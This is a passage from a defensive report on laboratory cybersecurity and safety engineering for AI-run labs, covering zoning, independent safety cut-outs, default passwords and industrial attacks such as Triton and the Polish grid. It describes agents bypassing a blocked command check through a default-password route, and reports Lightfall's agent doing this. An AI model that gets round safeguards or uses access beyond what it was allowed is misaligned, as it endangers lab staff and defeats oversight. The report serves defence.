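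Installing an agent on the instrument PC can have the same effect, because the agent must contact its language model on the vendor's servers. CISA advises buyers to ask whether a product can run on-site or without a continuous internet connection. A local model would remove the outside connection, but the agent would still be inside the zone with direct access to the controller.

Instrument PCs can also be too old for direct outside connections. NCSC advises treating an instrument's software as obsolete if it needs an operating system that no longer gets security updates, even if the software itself is current. It recommends putting an up-to-date computer between an obsolete machine and any outside network, and regards segmentation as a temporary measure until the owner can replace the machine.

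Manufacturers often want remote access to the instruments they maintain. On an undivided network, a contractor who connects to service one instrument could reach all the others, and so could an agent running on the contractor's computer. More than one facility in the Trusted CI study worried about vendors' unrestricted access. Some gave vendors a dedicated communication channel, and some used special offline laptops to install updates. NCSC recommends that vendors share one entrance in the buffer instead of each having their own.

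**Message buses.** Many programs in an automated laboratory can exchange messages through a shared service called a message bus. One program publishes a message under a topic such as "reactor temperature", and every program subscribed to that topic receives it. A simple firewall can allow or block a connection to the bus, but it can't filter messages by topic. If the agent has permission to publish on every topic, it may be able to send a command to the valve over the same connection it uses to report a result. The bus has to restrict which programs can publish on each topic, or the laboratory needs separate buses for readings and commands.

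An agent using the Model Hardware Standard can find devices by itself, so on an undivided network it might discover the hydrogen PLC as well as the plate reader. Many discovery methods work only within one part of a network, so zones can limit what an agent finds unless someone sets up a service that relays discovery messages between zones. CISA also warns that actively scanning a control network can knock older devices offline, which an agent could do by accident while looking for instruments.

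**Campus networks.** A university network has to serve students, visitors and whatever computers they bring. If a laboratory connects its instruments to that network without its own firewall, all those computers may be able to reach them. Adams and colleagues describe a similar problem on research ships, where scientists visiting for two or three weeks connect their own underwater vehicles and computers to the ship's network. They also found that a host university's security policy may not cover everything physical equipment needs.

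Shared logins can weaken the boundary even when the cables and firewalls are set up correctly. CISA advises against directly connecting the login systems of the office and control networks, because an intruder with an office account could use it to move into the control network. An agent that runs under a researcher's university account could enter the control network the same way if the jump host accepts that account. CISA (2026) lists privilege escalation, in which a program gains more permissions than its owner intended, among the risks of AI agents. The example laboratory should therefore give the agent an account that works only on the order service and the copy of the results.

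## Why should safety systems be separate from control systems?

In the example laboratory's zone plan, no other zone can send commands to the safety equipment. This follows the engineering principle that whatever can make machinery dangerous must not be able to disable the protection against that danger. The agent, the scheduler and the temperature controller can each overheat the reactor. If the only protection is a maximum temperature stored in the controller, one fault in the controller can both overheat the solvent and remove the limit. The heater's separate cut-out would still work after such a fault.

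A command check can't replace the cut-out, because some dangers don't begin with a command. If the relay that supplies the heater sticks closed, the reactor keeps heating even if every program in the laboratory works correctly.

### Functional safety

The International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes the main standards in this field, defines functional safety as the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs (IEC, 2022). A thick wall around the reactor protects people without responding to anything, but the cut-out protects them only if it measures the temperature, determines that it is too high and switches off the heater.

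The general standard is IEC 61508, and IEC 61511 applies it to refineries, chemical plants and similar sites. Both use safety integrity levels (SILs), which rate how dependably a safety function works when something goes wrong. At SIL 1, a function that has to act no more than about once a year may fail between 1 time in 10 and 1 time in 100 when it is needed. Each higher level is ten times stricter, up to SIL 4. A level applies to the whole chain from sensor to switch, and the standards also set requirements for design and software, so a laboratory can't reach a level just by buying one reliable part.

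Testing matters as much as the quality of the parts, because a broken cut-out looks the same as a working one until the reactor overheats. Suppose this kind of cut-out fails about once in 50 years and a technician tests it once a year. A failure goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the chance that the cut-out is broken at any moment is 0.02 failures per year × 0.5 years = 0.01, or 1 in 100. If the technician tests it every five years instead, the chance rises to 1 in 20.

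### How a shared fault changes the risk

Suppose the reactor would overheat dangerously once a year without protection, and the cut-out fails 1 time in 100. The expected number of harmful events is:

1 × 0.01 = 0.01 a year

That is one in a century. But the calculation assumes that whatever makes the reactor overheat has no effect on the cut-out. Suppose instead that in 5% of cases a shared fault disables the cut-out as well. Harm is certain in those cases, and the cut-out works as before in the other 95%:

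0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595 a year

The laboratory can now expect a harmful event about every 17 years, roughly six times as often as before. These numbers are illustrative, but they show where to spend money. A cut-out that is ten times more reliable would lower the rate only to about 0.051 harmful events a year, because the shared fault would remain. Keeping the original cut-out and reducing the shared fault from 5% of cases to 1% would lower it to about 0.02.

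Engineers call such events common-cause failures. Primatech's *Common Cause Failure in SIL Determination* describes these as multiple failures that happen at nearly the same time from a single shared cause. The examples in IEC (2003), an early edition of the guidance on applying IEC 61511, include corrosion, software errors, power supplies and human errors. Two separate thermometers in the reactor can also fail from a shared cause. If the solvent level falls below both of them, both measure cool air. Attaching the cut-out's sensor to the heater would avoid this.

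The worst case is a shared part whose failure both creates the danger and disables the protection against it. IEC describes a tank with one level sensor for both control and safety. If the sensor reads falsely low, the controller opens the valve to fill the tank, and the safety system can't detect the high level because it relies on the same reading. The guidance adds the dangerous failure rate of any such shared part directly to the total, as with the 0.05 in the calculation above.

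An agent could also increase how often the safety system has to act. The same guidance warns that uncontrolled changes to a control system can have this effect, and an agent that tries new settings every night makes many changes. If dangerous overheating became four times as frequent, both results would be about four times as high.

### What needs to be separate

According to the guidance, plants generally use separate sensors, valves or switches, decision-making devices, and wiring for safety and control. A single sensor shared by both systems rarely meets even the requirements of SIL 1, and higher levels normally need separate sensors.

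A shared valve causes a similar problem. If the hydrogen valve jams open, neither the PLC nor the safety system can close it, so a second valve is safer. Where the two systems share a valve, the safety system should override the control system, usually by cutting the power at the valve. If the valve needs power to stay open against a spring, the spring then closes it whatever the PLC commands.

Separate hardware can still run the same software. Two controllers of the same model protect against a random breakdown in one of them, but a programming error may affect both. Using different technologies reduces this risk, but technicians then have to maintain equipment they may not know well. The IEC accepts identical technology up to SIL 3 if the designers deal with common causes of failure.

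Maintenance access can be an easily overlooked link between the safety and control systems. Staff need to be able to change the maximum temperature on an over-temperature cut-out when the laboratory changes solvents. If the program for doing this is on the same instrument PC as an agent, the agent may be able to raise the limit, even though the cut-out has its own sensor and wiring. A cut-out that a person adjusts with a dial or a locked switch avoids this problem.

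IEC advises that, after a safety system has stopped a process, restarting should normally require a manual action by an operator. This is especially useful with agents because they have retried failed actions on foaming samples and a jammed motor. The agent in the example laboratory should be able to read that the cut-out has tripped, but not reset it.

IEC doesn't always require physical separation. Designers may share equipment between the control and safety systems if they can show that neither failures of the control system nor work on it can dangerously affect the safety system. The 2003 guidance is no longer current, but the design requirements in a later edition of the main standard (IEC, 2016) still include measures against common-cause failures.

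### Simple protection for a chemistry laboratory

A small laboratory can follow these principles without a refinery's safety computers. Hardwired protection uses mechanical parts or simple electrical circuits that work without software. In a report for the US Department of Defense, Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study*, recommend pressure relief valves as one physical layer of protection and note that safety logic built from relays carries less risk of cyberattack. Four such devices would suit the example laboratory:

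| Protection | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Over-temperature cut-out | A separate sensor opens the heater's circuit above a set temperature | Heat from the reaction itself |
| Pressure relief valve | Excess pressure pushes the valve open against a spring | A reaction that makes gas faster than the valve can release it |
| Gas shut-off | A gas detector or a power failure cuts the current, and a spring closes the valve | Gas that has already escaped |
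| Guard door | Opening the door cuts power to the robot arm's motors | A person who is already inside when the door closes |

The relief valve is the most independent of these because it needs no electricity. However, its outlet has to lead somewhere safe, or the valve will release hydrogen and solvent vapour into the room. Unlike a command check, the guard door keeps protecting people while the arm is moving.

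The same human error can affect both a control system and a hardwired safety device. If one person takes the controller's maximum temperature and the cut-out's setting from the same incorrect data sheet, both devices will allow the same dangerous temperature. A second person should therefore work out the cut-out's setting from a different source.

These devices also make a laboratory less flexible. A cut-out set for one solvent may stop a safe experiment with another, and somebody has to come in to adjust the cut-out. This is a minor inconvenience for a laboratory that changes solvents once a week. One that changes them every night might choose a fixed setting that is safe for all of them and give up the hotter experiments.

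Switching off the power doesn't always make equipment safe. For example, a reaction that produces its own heat may need an electric cooling pump to keep running. For equipment that doesn't move to a safe state when it loses power, IEC suggests considering a local way to put it in one manually. An emergency-stop button can supplement all of these devices, but somebody has to notice the danger in time to press it.

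### ITER and particle accelerators

Large research facilities often separate the systems that protect the machine from those that protect people. ITER, an international fusion experiment under construction in southern France, has a central control system called CODAC that links 220 local instrumentation and control systems. ITER states that its interlock system, which protects the machine, and its safety systems, which cover personnel and nuclear safety, are decoupled from CODAC and act fully independently. *Configurable real-time emergency pulse termination system for investment protection* (García Siguero, 2026) shows the same division into control, interlocks and safety.

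The interlock system at ITER, a fusion project, has one part for each plant system and another that coordinates protection between them. It is supposed to ensure that no failure of the ordinary controls can seriously damage the machine, according to a presentation by CERN (2016), the European particle physics laboratory. An independent system can still use software. ITER's *Control systems* describes interlock cabinets that contain PLCs, servers and programmable chips. ITER has not begun its fusion experiments, so this is evidence of how experienced engineers design such systems, not of how well the design works.

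Cappelli (2025) reviews the control systems for IFMIF-DONES, a planned facility in Spain that will use a particle accelerator to test materials for fusion reactors. The review describes a similar division into control, machine protection and safety.

At accelerator laboratories such as SLAC in California and CERN, personnel protection systems keep people away from the beams. Before a run, staff search the tunnel and lock its doors. If somebody opens a door during the run, the system stops the beam, and the operators' ordinary software can't override this system. Lightfall's developers relied on this kind of system when they placed their agent outside the safety envelope.

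A small laboratory could also use separate systems to protect equipment and people. Software might stop the robot arm from hitting the plate reader, while a hardwired guard door protects people. If the software gave too many false alarms, staff could switch it off for a day and the door would still protect them. When a single system does both jobs, staff who are tired of false alarms about equipment may disable their own protection too.

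### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits, government files and other documents.

The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had developed two earlier machines with a French company by adding a computer to equipment that could work without one. One of them, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the electron beam. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer from the start, so the machine relied more on software for safety and lacked some of the earlier hardware protections.

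The Therac-25 could treat a patient with electrons or with X-rays produced from those electrons. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times as great, because a filter absorbed much of the radiation. A turntable moved the right parts into the beam's path for each kind of treatment. If the machine produced the stronger beam with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive a lethal dose. The same software positioned the turntable, checked its position and turned on the beam, so errors in that software could both create the danger and keep the check from detecting it.

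In March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electron. The software missed part of the change because it was still setting up the machine. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations suggested he received 16,500 to 25,000 in less than a second. The beam had overwhelmed the detectors, so the display showed a dose far below the prescribed one. The operator was used to harmless faults, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. The patient died five months later from complications of the overdose. In April, a second patient at the centre received an overdose in the same way and died three weeks later.

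A different programming error caused the last overdose, at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. A counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, and whenever it did, the software skipped its check of the turntable. The operator happened to press a button at one of those moments.

AECL had warnings before most of these accidents. After the second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL suspected a faulty switch but couldn't reproduce the fault. It modified the machine and claimed that the changes had made it at least 100,000 times safer. In September, a consultant hired by the clinic's owner recommended adding a device, independent of the computer, to check the turntable's position. Canada's radiation regulator asked for one in November, but AECL did not install it then. Four of the six overdoses came after the consultant's recommendation. The device might not have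 prevented all four, because the software errors differed.

At the University of Chicago, new students using a Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers as often as three times a week. A physicist there traced this to the same programming error that had caused the Therac-25 overdoses in Tyler. The Therac-20's independent circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the error was only a nuisance.

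After the last accident, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that software alone could not ensure safe operation. AECL then added a hardware interlock for the turntable and a circuit that stopped the beam after a single excessive pulse.

Nobody officially investigated the accidents, and Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that only partial information exists about how AECL developed the software. The comparison with the Therac-20 is still convincing because it does not depend on knowing why the programmer made the mistake.

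Leveson and Turner conclude that engineers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. A laboratory could easily repeat AECL's mistake by replacing an old heater that has a mechanical cut-out with a new one that has only software limits. A long run without accidents would not show that the new heater was safe. The machine in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident. AECL's safety analysis had put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, but it left out programming errors.

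Leveson (2017) wrote in *The Therac-25* that software still often replaced standard hardware backups in medical devices, aircraft and nuclear power plants, and often controlled the backups that remained.

### The Triton attack

Separate safety hardware is not enough if other computers can reprogram it. In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers of a refinery in Saudi Arabia. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) and E&E News identify the refinery as Petro Rabigh. The controllers detected dangerous conditions and could shut down the process automatically. An investigator told E&E News that the worst case could have included an explosion or a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide.

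By May 2017, the intruders had entered the company's office network through a poorly configured firewall. They then moved into the control network, reached the safety controllers from there, and installed malicious software later known as Triton. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that the intruders designed Triton to stop the safety systems from working while the plant appeared to operate normally. The department charged an employee of a Russian defence research institute, but no court has ruled on the allegation.

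On 2 June, the intruders accidentally shut down one safety controller, which halted the refinery. Specialists from the controller's manufacturer, Schneider Electric, ran tests at the plant and took the controller to their laboratory. They found nothing very unusual and attributed the shutdown to a mechanical fault. The refinery restarted after a week, and the intruders kept their access for another two months.

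On the evening of 4 August, six controllers started a safety shutdown. The control room's screens showed nothing unusual. This time the company called in cybersecurity investigators, who found the malicious software. The refinery stayed shut for ten days and lost an estimated $938,000 in revenue, but the attack caused no physical damage.

The shutdowns are partly reassuring. Each controller had several processors that were supposed to run the same program. In August, the copies failed a comparison, so the controllers brought the plant to a safe state rather than run a program they could not validate. But the FBI attributes the anomaly to bugs in the malicious software. Better-written software might have passed the comparison and left the refinery running without dependable protection.

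The refinery had separate safety controllers, but Jeffries and colleagues found that the company had not properly separated the safety network from the rest and that poor security practices had allowed the reprogramming. Each controller had a key switch that determined whether it accepted a new program. E&E News reports that the intruders could overwrite only the controllers that staff had left in "program" mode. The refinery therefore had not separated the controllers' maintenance access either.

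The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) recommends putting safety systems on isolated networks and never connecting the computers that program them to any other network. It also recommends one-way gateways for data that other programs need, locked cabinets for the controllers, and an alarm whenever a key is in the "program" position.

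The refinery intruders were skilled and broke in deliberately, so the attack doesn't show how often an AI agent might do something similar. But an agent might not need much skill if a laboratory installed its safety controller's programming software on the agent's own computer. A key switch would help there too, because an agent couldn't turn it without both a robot arm and the key.

The June shutdown also shows the danger of restarting too soon. If the cut-out in the example laboratory trips and nobody can find out why, staff should consider whether somebody or something has changed its settings. Until they know, they could limit themselves to experiments that would be safe without the cut-out.

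### How much can control and safety share?

Triton strengthened the case for keeping the two systems apart, but engineers still disagree about how far apart they need to be. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), guidance from an industry group for companies that buy such systems, describes four common arrangements:

| Arrangement | What control and safety share |
|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Nothing. Each has its own controllers, network and programming computer |
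| Interfaced | A simple data link between their controllers |
| Integrated | A network, and sometimes the programming computer |
| Common | The same controller, sometimes even the same processor |

At the time, integrated systems were becoming more common, while few plants used one controller for both.

Sharing between control and safety systems can save money on equipment, spare parts and training. A single supplier can also design against failures that would affect both functions, for example by using different hardware and software for each, and have an outside body certify the result. A buyer who uses two suppliers may assume that their devices have no weaknesses in common.

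Sharing data can also make a plant safer. If the safety system's thermometer reads 95 °C and the controller's reads 80 °C, a program that compares them can alert somebody to a fault before either system fails completely. For safety systems with several sensors, IEC also describes having the control system use the middle of three readings. If the reactor's three thermometers read 80, 81 and 25 °C because one has slipped out of the liquid, the controller uses 80 and doesn't overheat the solvent.

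The 61508 Association warns that when control and safety systems are integrated, the same person or team may design, change and maintain both, so that one misunderstanding affects both. Integration also increases cybersecurity risks, and if control and safety belong in different network zones, it is hard to decide which zone a shared programming computer should go in. A shared controller makes it harder to demonstrate that the two functions are independent.

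Safety systems should also be separate because control systems generally change far more often. If both run on one controller, engineers may have to check that the safety function still works after each change to the control program. That work might be manageable at a refinery a few times a year, but not in a self-driving laboratory whose agent rewrites its procedures every night.

Most of the benefits of sharing come from reading the safety system's data, which doesn't require being able to send it commands. The example laboratory could send the cut-out's temperature readings to the supervision zone through an electrical isolator, which keeps a fault on one side from affecting the other. The scheduler and the agent could then compare readings from both thermometers, but neither could change the cut-out. A shared controller would also save little money here, since a simple cut-out costs little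 compared with a robot arm.

A laboratory that buys a finished instrument may not be able to choose whether its safety system is separate from its control system. The manufacturer may have put the temperature control and the over-temperature limit on the same circuit board, and the buyer can't tell from the outside whether they share a sensor or a processor. The buyer can ask the manufacturer and, if the answer is unclear, fit an external cut-out that switches off the heater's power, provided the instrument is safe when it loses power.

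## What risk do devices with default or missing passwords bring?

A command check can block a command to heat the example reactor above 90 °C, but that does little good if the reactor's controller accepts a 120 °C setting from any other computer on the network. Many devices would accept it because the manufacturer prints their password in the manual, nobody has turned on their password protection, or their communication format has no place for a password.

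### How a device comes to obey anybody

Default credentials are a user name and password set by the manufacturer, the same on many devices and often printed in the manual. They let a technician set up a new device, and they do no harm if the technician changes them afterward. If nobody changes them, anyone who finds the password in the manual can log in.

Other devices never check who is sending a command. Modbus, an industrial message format from 1979 that is still common, originally had no user names or passwords, so a controller that uses it carries out any correctly written command it receives. This was reasonable when the controller was connected only to one computer in a locked room, because nothing else could send it commands.

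Laboratories often remove this protection without noticing. Suppose the example reactor's temperature controller has only an old serial port, made for a single cable. To let the scheduler reach it, somebody buys a serial-to-network converter, a small box that puts the port on the network. The converter's settings page has a default password, and the controller has no password. Any computer that can reach the converter may now be able to set the temperature without going through the command check, which examines only what passes through the scheduler.

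An agent could find this route during ordinary work. Suppose the temperature readings stop. While investigating, the agent looks up the converter's manual, finds the default password and logs in to restart the device. It can now reach the controller by a route that doesn't enforce the 90 °C limit. If the command check later rejects a setting, the agent may try the new route, as Lightfall's agent did when the software blocked it. Deleting the manual from the laboratory's files would not help much, because the agent may find it online or know the password from its training.

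### Water controllers in 2023 and a Norwegian dam

In November 2023, intruders took over controllers made by Unitronics at water utilities in the United States. CISA's *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023) attributes the breaches to poor password security and exposure to the internet. The intruders needed little skill to get in. IC3's *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors*, a joint advisory from several governments' agencies, attributes the campaign to a group affiliated with Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The intruders left a political message on the controllers' screens, but the physical effects were small. One utility took its system offline and ran the equipment by hand, with no known risk to its drinking water.

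On 7 April 2025, intruders opened a gate at a dam in Bremanger, in western Norway, and water ran out for four hours before anyone noticed, according to Reuters' *Norway spy chief blames Russian hackers for dam sabotage in April* (2025). Hackread's *Norwegian Dam Valve Forced Open for Hours in Cyberattack* puts the extra flow at 497 litres a second, or about 7 million litres in total. The release endangered nobody because the riverbed could carry 20,000 litres a second.

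Officials suspect that a weak password protected the valve's control panel, which anybody could reach over the web. A weak password is not quite the same as a default one, and the dam's technical manager was speculating when he gave it as the cause. Norway's security service, PST, blamed a pro-Russian group, and its *National Threat Assessment 2026* (2026) calls the operation unsophisticated, with limited potential for damage. *Need for continuous increased vigilance and heightened preparedness*, from Norway's petroleum regulator, Havtil, mentions a second, similar attack on an industrial system. PST considers the two attacks connected but has not named the second target.

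This incident caused no harm because the river could carry the extra water. A hydrogen valve left open for four hours in an empty laboratory could fill the room with an explosive mixture, even if the person or program that opened it had no more skill than the intruders in Bremanger.

### The attack on Polish energy sites

The best evidence about default credentials comes from Poland, where an intruder attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms on 29 December 2025. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, by one of the country's national teams for computer security incidents, examines the substations that connect the farms to the grid. The intruder came in through remote-access accounts that required no second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Default credentials then made it easy to damage the equipment inside:

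| Equipment | Its job | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-control units | Let the grid operator monitor and control the substation | Damaged software stopped them from working |
| Protection relays | Detect electrical faults and isolate them | In two cases they shut down and could not restart |
| Operators' computers | Show staff the state of the substation | At some sites, malicious software damaged their data |
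| Serial-to-network converters | Connect older devices to the network | The intruder reset them and made them unreachable at every site |

The grid operators lost contact with the farms and could not control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska warns that the intruder had enough access to interrupt generation as well. Even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilized the Polish grid at the time.

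The intruder logged in without having to guess wherever staff had kept the default password on the operators' computers. When a computer had a different password, the intruder tried to break it, failed, and left the computer undamaged. Sites that changed their passwords may also have been better protected in other ways. But the sites faced the same intruder in the same campaign, so this rough comparison is still unusually direct evidence that changing a password helps.

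The relays protect equipment and people from electrical faults, so a default password on one can let someone disable that protection. The default account would have switched itself off if the installers had followed the manufacturer's recommendations. Gas detectors and safety controllers also protect people, so a laboratory that buys one with a network connection should check its password first.

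CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes worse physical effects on the same day at another site, a plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. The intruder got into the plant's network through a controller that had a built-in mobile modem and default credentials, then stopped other controllers and locked them with a new password. A steam turbine and the plant's water treatment shut down.

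Staff restored the controllers from backups, and customers kept their heat and electricity. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) credits the operators' quick response. But they started repairs at about 7:30 a.m., and the intruder stayed in the network until about 10:10. Staff had at first blamed a contractor doing maintenance. Someone who finds that a laboratory reactor has stopped unexpectedly could make the same mistake, and should cut its outside connections before restarting it.

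### American water utilities in July 2026

Another wave of attacks began in the United States on 27 July 2026. Within days, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents, according to FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The intruders reached controllers over the internet, changed their network addresses, and locked out the staff by "turning on and setting passwords". Since the intruders had to turn passwords on, those controllers presumably had none before the attack.

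Some utilities lost water pressure and some had flooding. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. CISA (2026) reports that some utilities told customers to boil their water and that some ran equipment by hand for long periods. In August, CISA said more than 100 systems had been targeted, according to Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* (2026). Many of the controllers were connected directly to a mobile modem.

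The damage depended on what each controller did. A utility that lost a controller used only for monitoring could no longer see part of its system, while one that lost a controller running a pump could lose the pump too. The effects were also smaller where staff could switch to manual operation. In the example laboratory, changing a default password is therefore much less urgent on the plate reader than on the reactor.

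### What is known about laboratories

These were deliberate attacks on industrial sites, not mistakes by agents in laboratories, but laboratories use some of the same equipment. They connect balances, pumps and older instruments through serial-to-network converters, and in Poland the intruder disabled every accessible converter of this kind at the farms.

Public advisories also describe weak access controls on equipment that laboratories use:

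- **Robot arms.** In 2018 the US Department of Homeland Security warned that a controller for arms from Universal Robots would run program code from any computer that could reach it.
- **Mobile robots.** In 2020 the security company Alias Robotics reported default passwords, and internal messages without authentication, in robots from the manufacturer MiR.
- **DNA sequencers.** In 2023 CISA and the US Food and Drug Administration warned that a flaw in several Illumina instruments could let somebody without a login take control over the network.

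The sequencer problem was a software flaw, so it needed an update rather than a new password. The robot-arm warning is the most relevant to physical harm because it concerns commands that move a heavy machine near people. Newer versions of these products may behave differently, and an advisory about a product doesn't describe how a particular laboratory has set it up.

Liquid handlers usually take their commands from an ordinary PC, so the PC's login may matter more than the robot's. If a group keeps its shared password on a note beside the screen, an agent that can see the bench through a camera could read it. Building controls are easy to forget because another department often manages them. Many buildings run their fans and dampers with BACnet, a protocol that usually does not check who sent a command. A laboratory that relies on ventilation to remove solvent vapour should find out whether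 the agent's computer can reach those controls.

It is much harder to say how common the problem is. Companies that scan the internet can count exposed industrial controllers, and *CISA Alert* (Gartner, 2026) gives such figures by manufacturer for the controllers in the July attacks. But a scan from outside can't detect a robot arm behind a university's firewall, and that arm may still be open to every computer on the campus network, including the one that runs the agent. Industrial figures cannot be converted into a rate for laboratories without inspections inside the laboratories themselves.

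### Finding the devices and changing their passwords

A laboratory can't protect a device it doesn't know about, so most advice starts with an inventory. The water utilities show that an inventory can be incomplete. CISA warns that operators, vendors and contractors install mobile modems that may not appear in any records and that routine scans may miss. Udinmwen (2026), in *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix*, reports hundreds of exposed water controllers, most of which contractors may have connected without the utilities realising. In a laboratory, someone should follow the cables from each instrument and ask the vendor whether the instrument has its own modem or wireless network.

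Changing the default passwords is the cheapest remedy and, judging by the Polish computers, it seems to work. CERT Polska recommends changing the credentials for every service on a device, because its web page and its maintenance login can have different passwords. After the attack in Poland, CISA advised operators to require their suppliers and installers to enforce password changes, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*.

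Changing a default password does not always keep intruders out. The intruder who reached the Polish heating plant got there through a mobile router at a wind farm, even though the installer had already changed that router's default password. CERT Polska could not determine whether the intruder had obtained the new password or used a flaw in the router. It also found that companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords at several sites, so one stolen password can open many devices. Resetting a device to its factory settings often restores the default password, so a technician who resets a jammed instrument may have to secure it again before reconnecting it.

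A password also doesn't block commands sent in a format that has no password check. Changing the password on the example converter's settings page would stop the agent from altering the settings, but the controller might still accept temperatures sent through the converter. The laboratory needs to test whether the agent can do either.

Manufacturers could prevent much of this risk by giving each device its own password or requiring a new one at the first login. CISA has urged manufacturers to stop using default passwords, and some laws now ban them for certain products. These measures will help with new equipment, but laboratories will keep using their old instruments for years.

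### Protecting devices that cannot protect themselves

Some devices will never get a proper login or an update. Udinmwen reports that 42% of the security flaws found in American water equipment have no fix. The usual remedy, similar to the one for obsolete instrument PCs, is to make a gateway (a better-protected computer or firewall) the only machine that can reach the device. In the reactor example, the converter would connect only to the gateway, which would accept temperature settings only from the scheduler.

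The FBI and EPA also recommend access lists, which tell a controller or firewall which computers it may accept commands from. An access list identifies the computer but not the program running on it, so if somebody installs the agent on the scheduler's computer, the agent's commands will get through along with the scheduler's. The agent should therefore run on its own machine, with no direct route to any device. The gateway also needs a strong login, since the intruder in Poland entered the wind and solar farms through the devices that served as their firewalls.

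The FBI and EPA list private mobile networks among the ways to isolate a controller that needs a modem. But CERT Polska found that the intruder reached the heating plant over such a network, because its settings let any connected device contact any other. A laboratory can follow the FBI and EPA's advice and still close this route by having the mobile operator block connections between devices, as CERT Polska recommends. CERT Polska also recommends treating a private network that the owner can't inspect as no more trustworthy than the internet.

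Where a controller has a key switch, like those at the Saudi refinery, the FBI and EPA advise leaving it in the "run" position, which blocks changes to the program, configuration and firmware. Staff need to check the program first, because the switch would also lock in a bad one. The switch may not block ordinary commands, such as setting a new temperature, so limits on such values have to be part of the locked program or enforced by a separate cut-out.

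### Keeping passwords away from the agent

An agent that writes code may read old scripts, configuration files and notebooks to learn how the equipment works, and researchers often leave passwords in them. The laboratory can move the passwords into the gateway, which then logs in to the device for the agent. The agent can ask the gateway to set the temperature to 80 °C without ever seeing the password. The laboratory also needs to change any password the agent has already read, because it may remain in the agent's logs or in text sent to the model's vendor.

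Hiding a password from the agent does not limit what the agent can do with it. At a large heat and power plant that the same intruder attacked in Poland, the remote-access device stored some users' logins and entered them automatically, so the intruder could connect to another computer inside without typing another password. A gateway that logs in as an administrator and forwards whatever the agent sends would have the same weakness. The gateway should instead use an account with only the permissions the task needs. If the device doesn't offer one, the gateway should accept only a short list of commands. In the example laboratory, that list would exclude commands that change the controller's maximum temperature or its password.

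## How has network separation failed in documented industrial incidents?

A gateway protects the example reactor only if nothing can reach the controller without going through it. The Norwegian dam's control panel and many of the American water controllers were open to the internet, so their attackers had hardly any boundary to cross. Other sites had, or thought they had, a boundary between their equipment and the outside world, and somebody got past it.

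The evidence about these cases is uneven. Investigators described the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid in detail, while all public information about the damage at a German steel mill comes from one short account.

### Stuxnet at Natanz

Stuxnet is malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, in 2009 and 2010. The plant's control network had no connection to the internet (an air gap). Researchers who studied the software concluded that it travelled on USB drives and on the computers of companies that worked with the plant. Someone then carried it into the control network, probably unknowingly.

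Once inside, Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens kept showing normal values. The trade magazine Drives & Controls, in *Cyber-attack causes ‘massive’ damage to German steel plant*, puts the number of damaged centrifuges at almost 3,000. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated about 1,000. Iran has not published an investigation, so both figures are outside estimates.

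Stuxnet also infected many thousands of computers elsewhere, but it interfered only with equipment arranged like the centrifuges at Natanz, which limited the physical damage to that plant.

An air gap stops network traffic, but people still need to bring in updates and take out results, which laboratories do routinely. If a researcher uses a USB stick to copy a method file from an office laptop to an isolated instrument PC, the stick becomes a route between the two networks that no firewall inspects.

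### The German steel mill

In 2014, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) disclosed that intruders had damaged a steel mill. The only first-hand account is in the agency's annual report, *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2014* (2014). According to *German Report Reveals Cyber Attack on Steel Plant* (Williams, 2015), the intruders got into the office network with emails written to fool particular employees, then moved into the production network. Several systems failed and staff could not shut down a blast furnace safely, causing what the BSI called "massive" damage.

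A blast furnace holds molten iron and hot gas, so cutting the power does not make it safe. The damage seems to have happened because the furnace could not be shut down in an orderly way, and the intruders may not have planned it. A laboratory agent could cause a similar problem without sending a dangerous setting. If it crashed the instrument PC that runs a cooling pump, a heat-producing reaction could overheat.

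Many articles retell this case, but they add little evidence. Lee, Assante and Conway based their case study, *German Steel Mill Cyber Attack*, on the BSI's public report. Williams dates the attack to 2014, although according to the article in Drives & Controls, the BSI gave neither the date nor the company's name. The public still doesn't know how the office and production networks were connected, or what kept the damage from being worse.

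### The Ukrainian grid in 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine. ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, interviewed the affected companies. Its alert, *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), attributes the outages to remote intrusions at three regional distribution companies. According to the alert, as quoted by Tripwire (2016), about 225,000 customers lost power.

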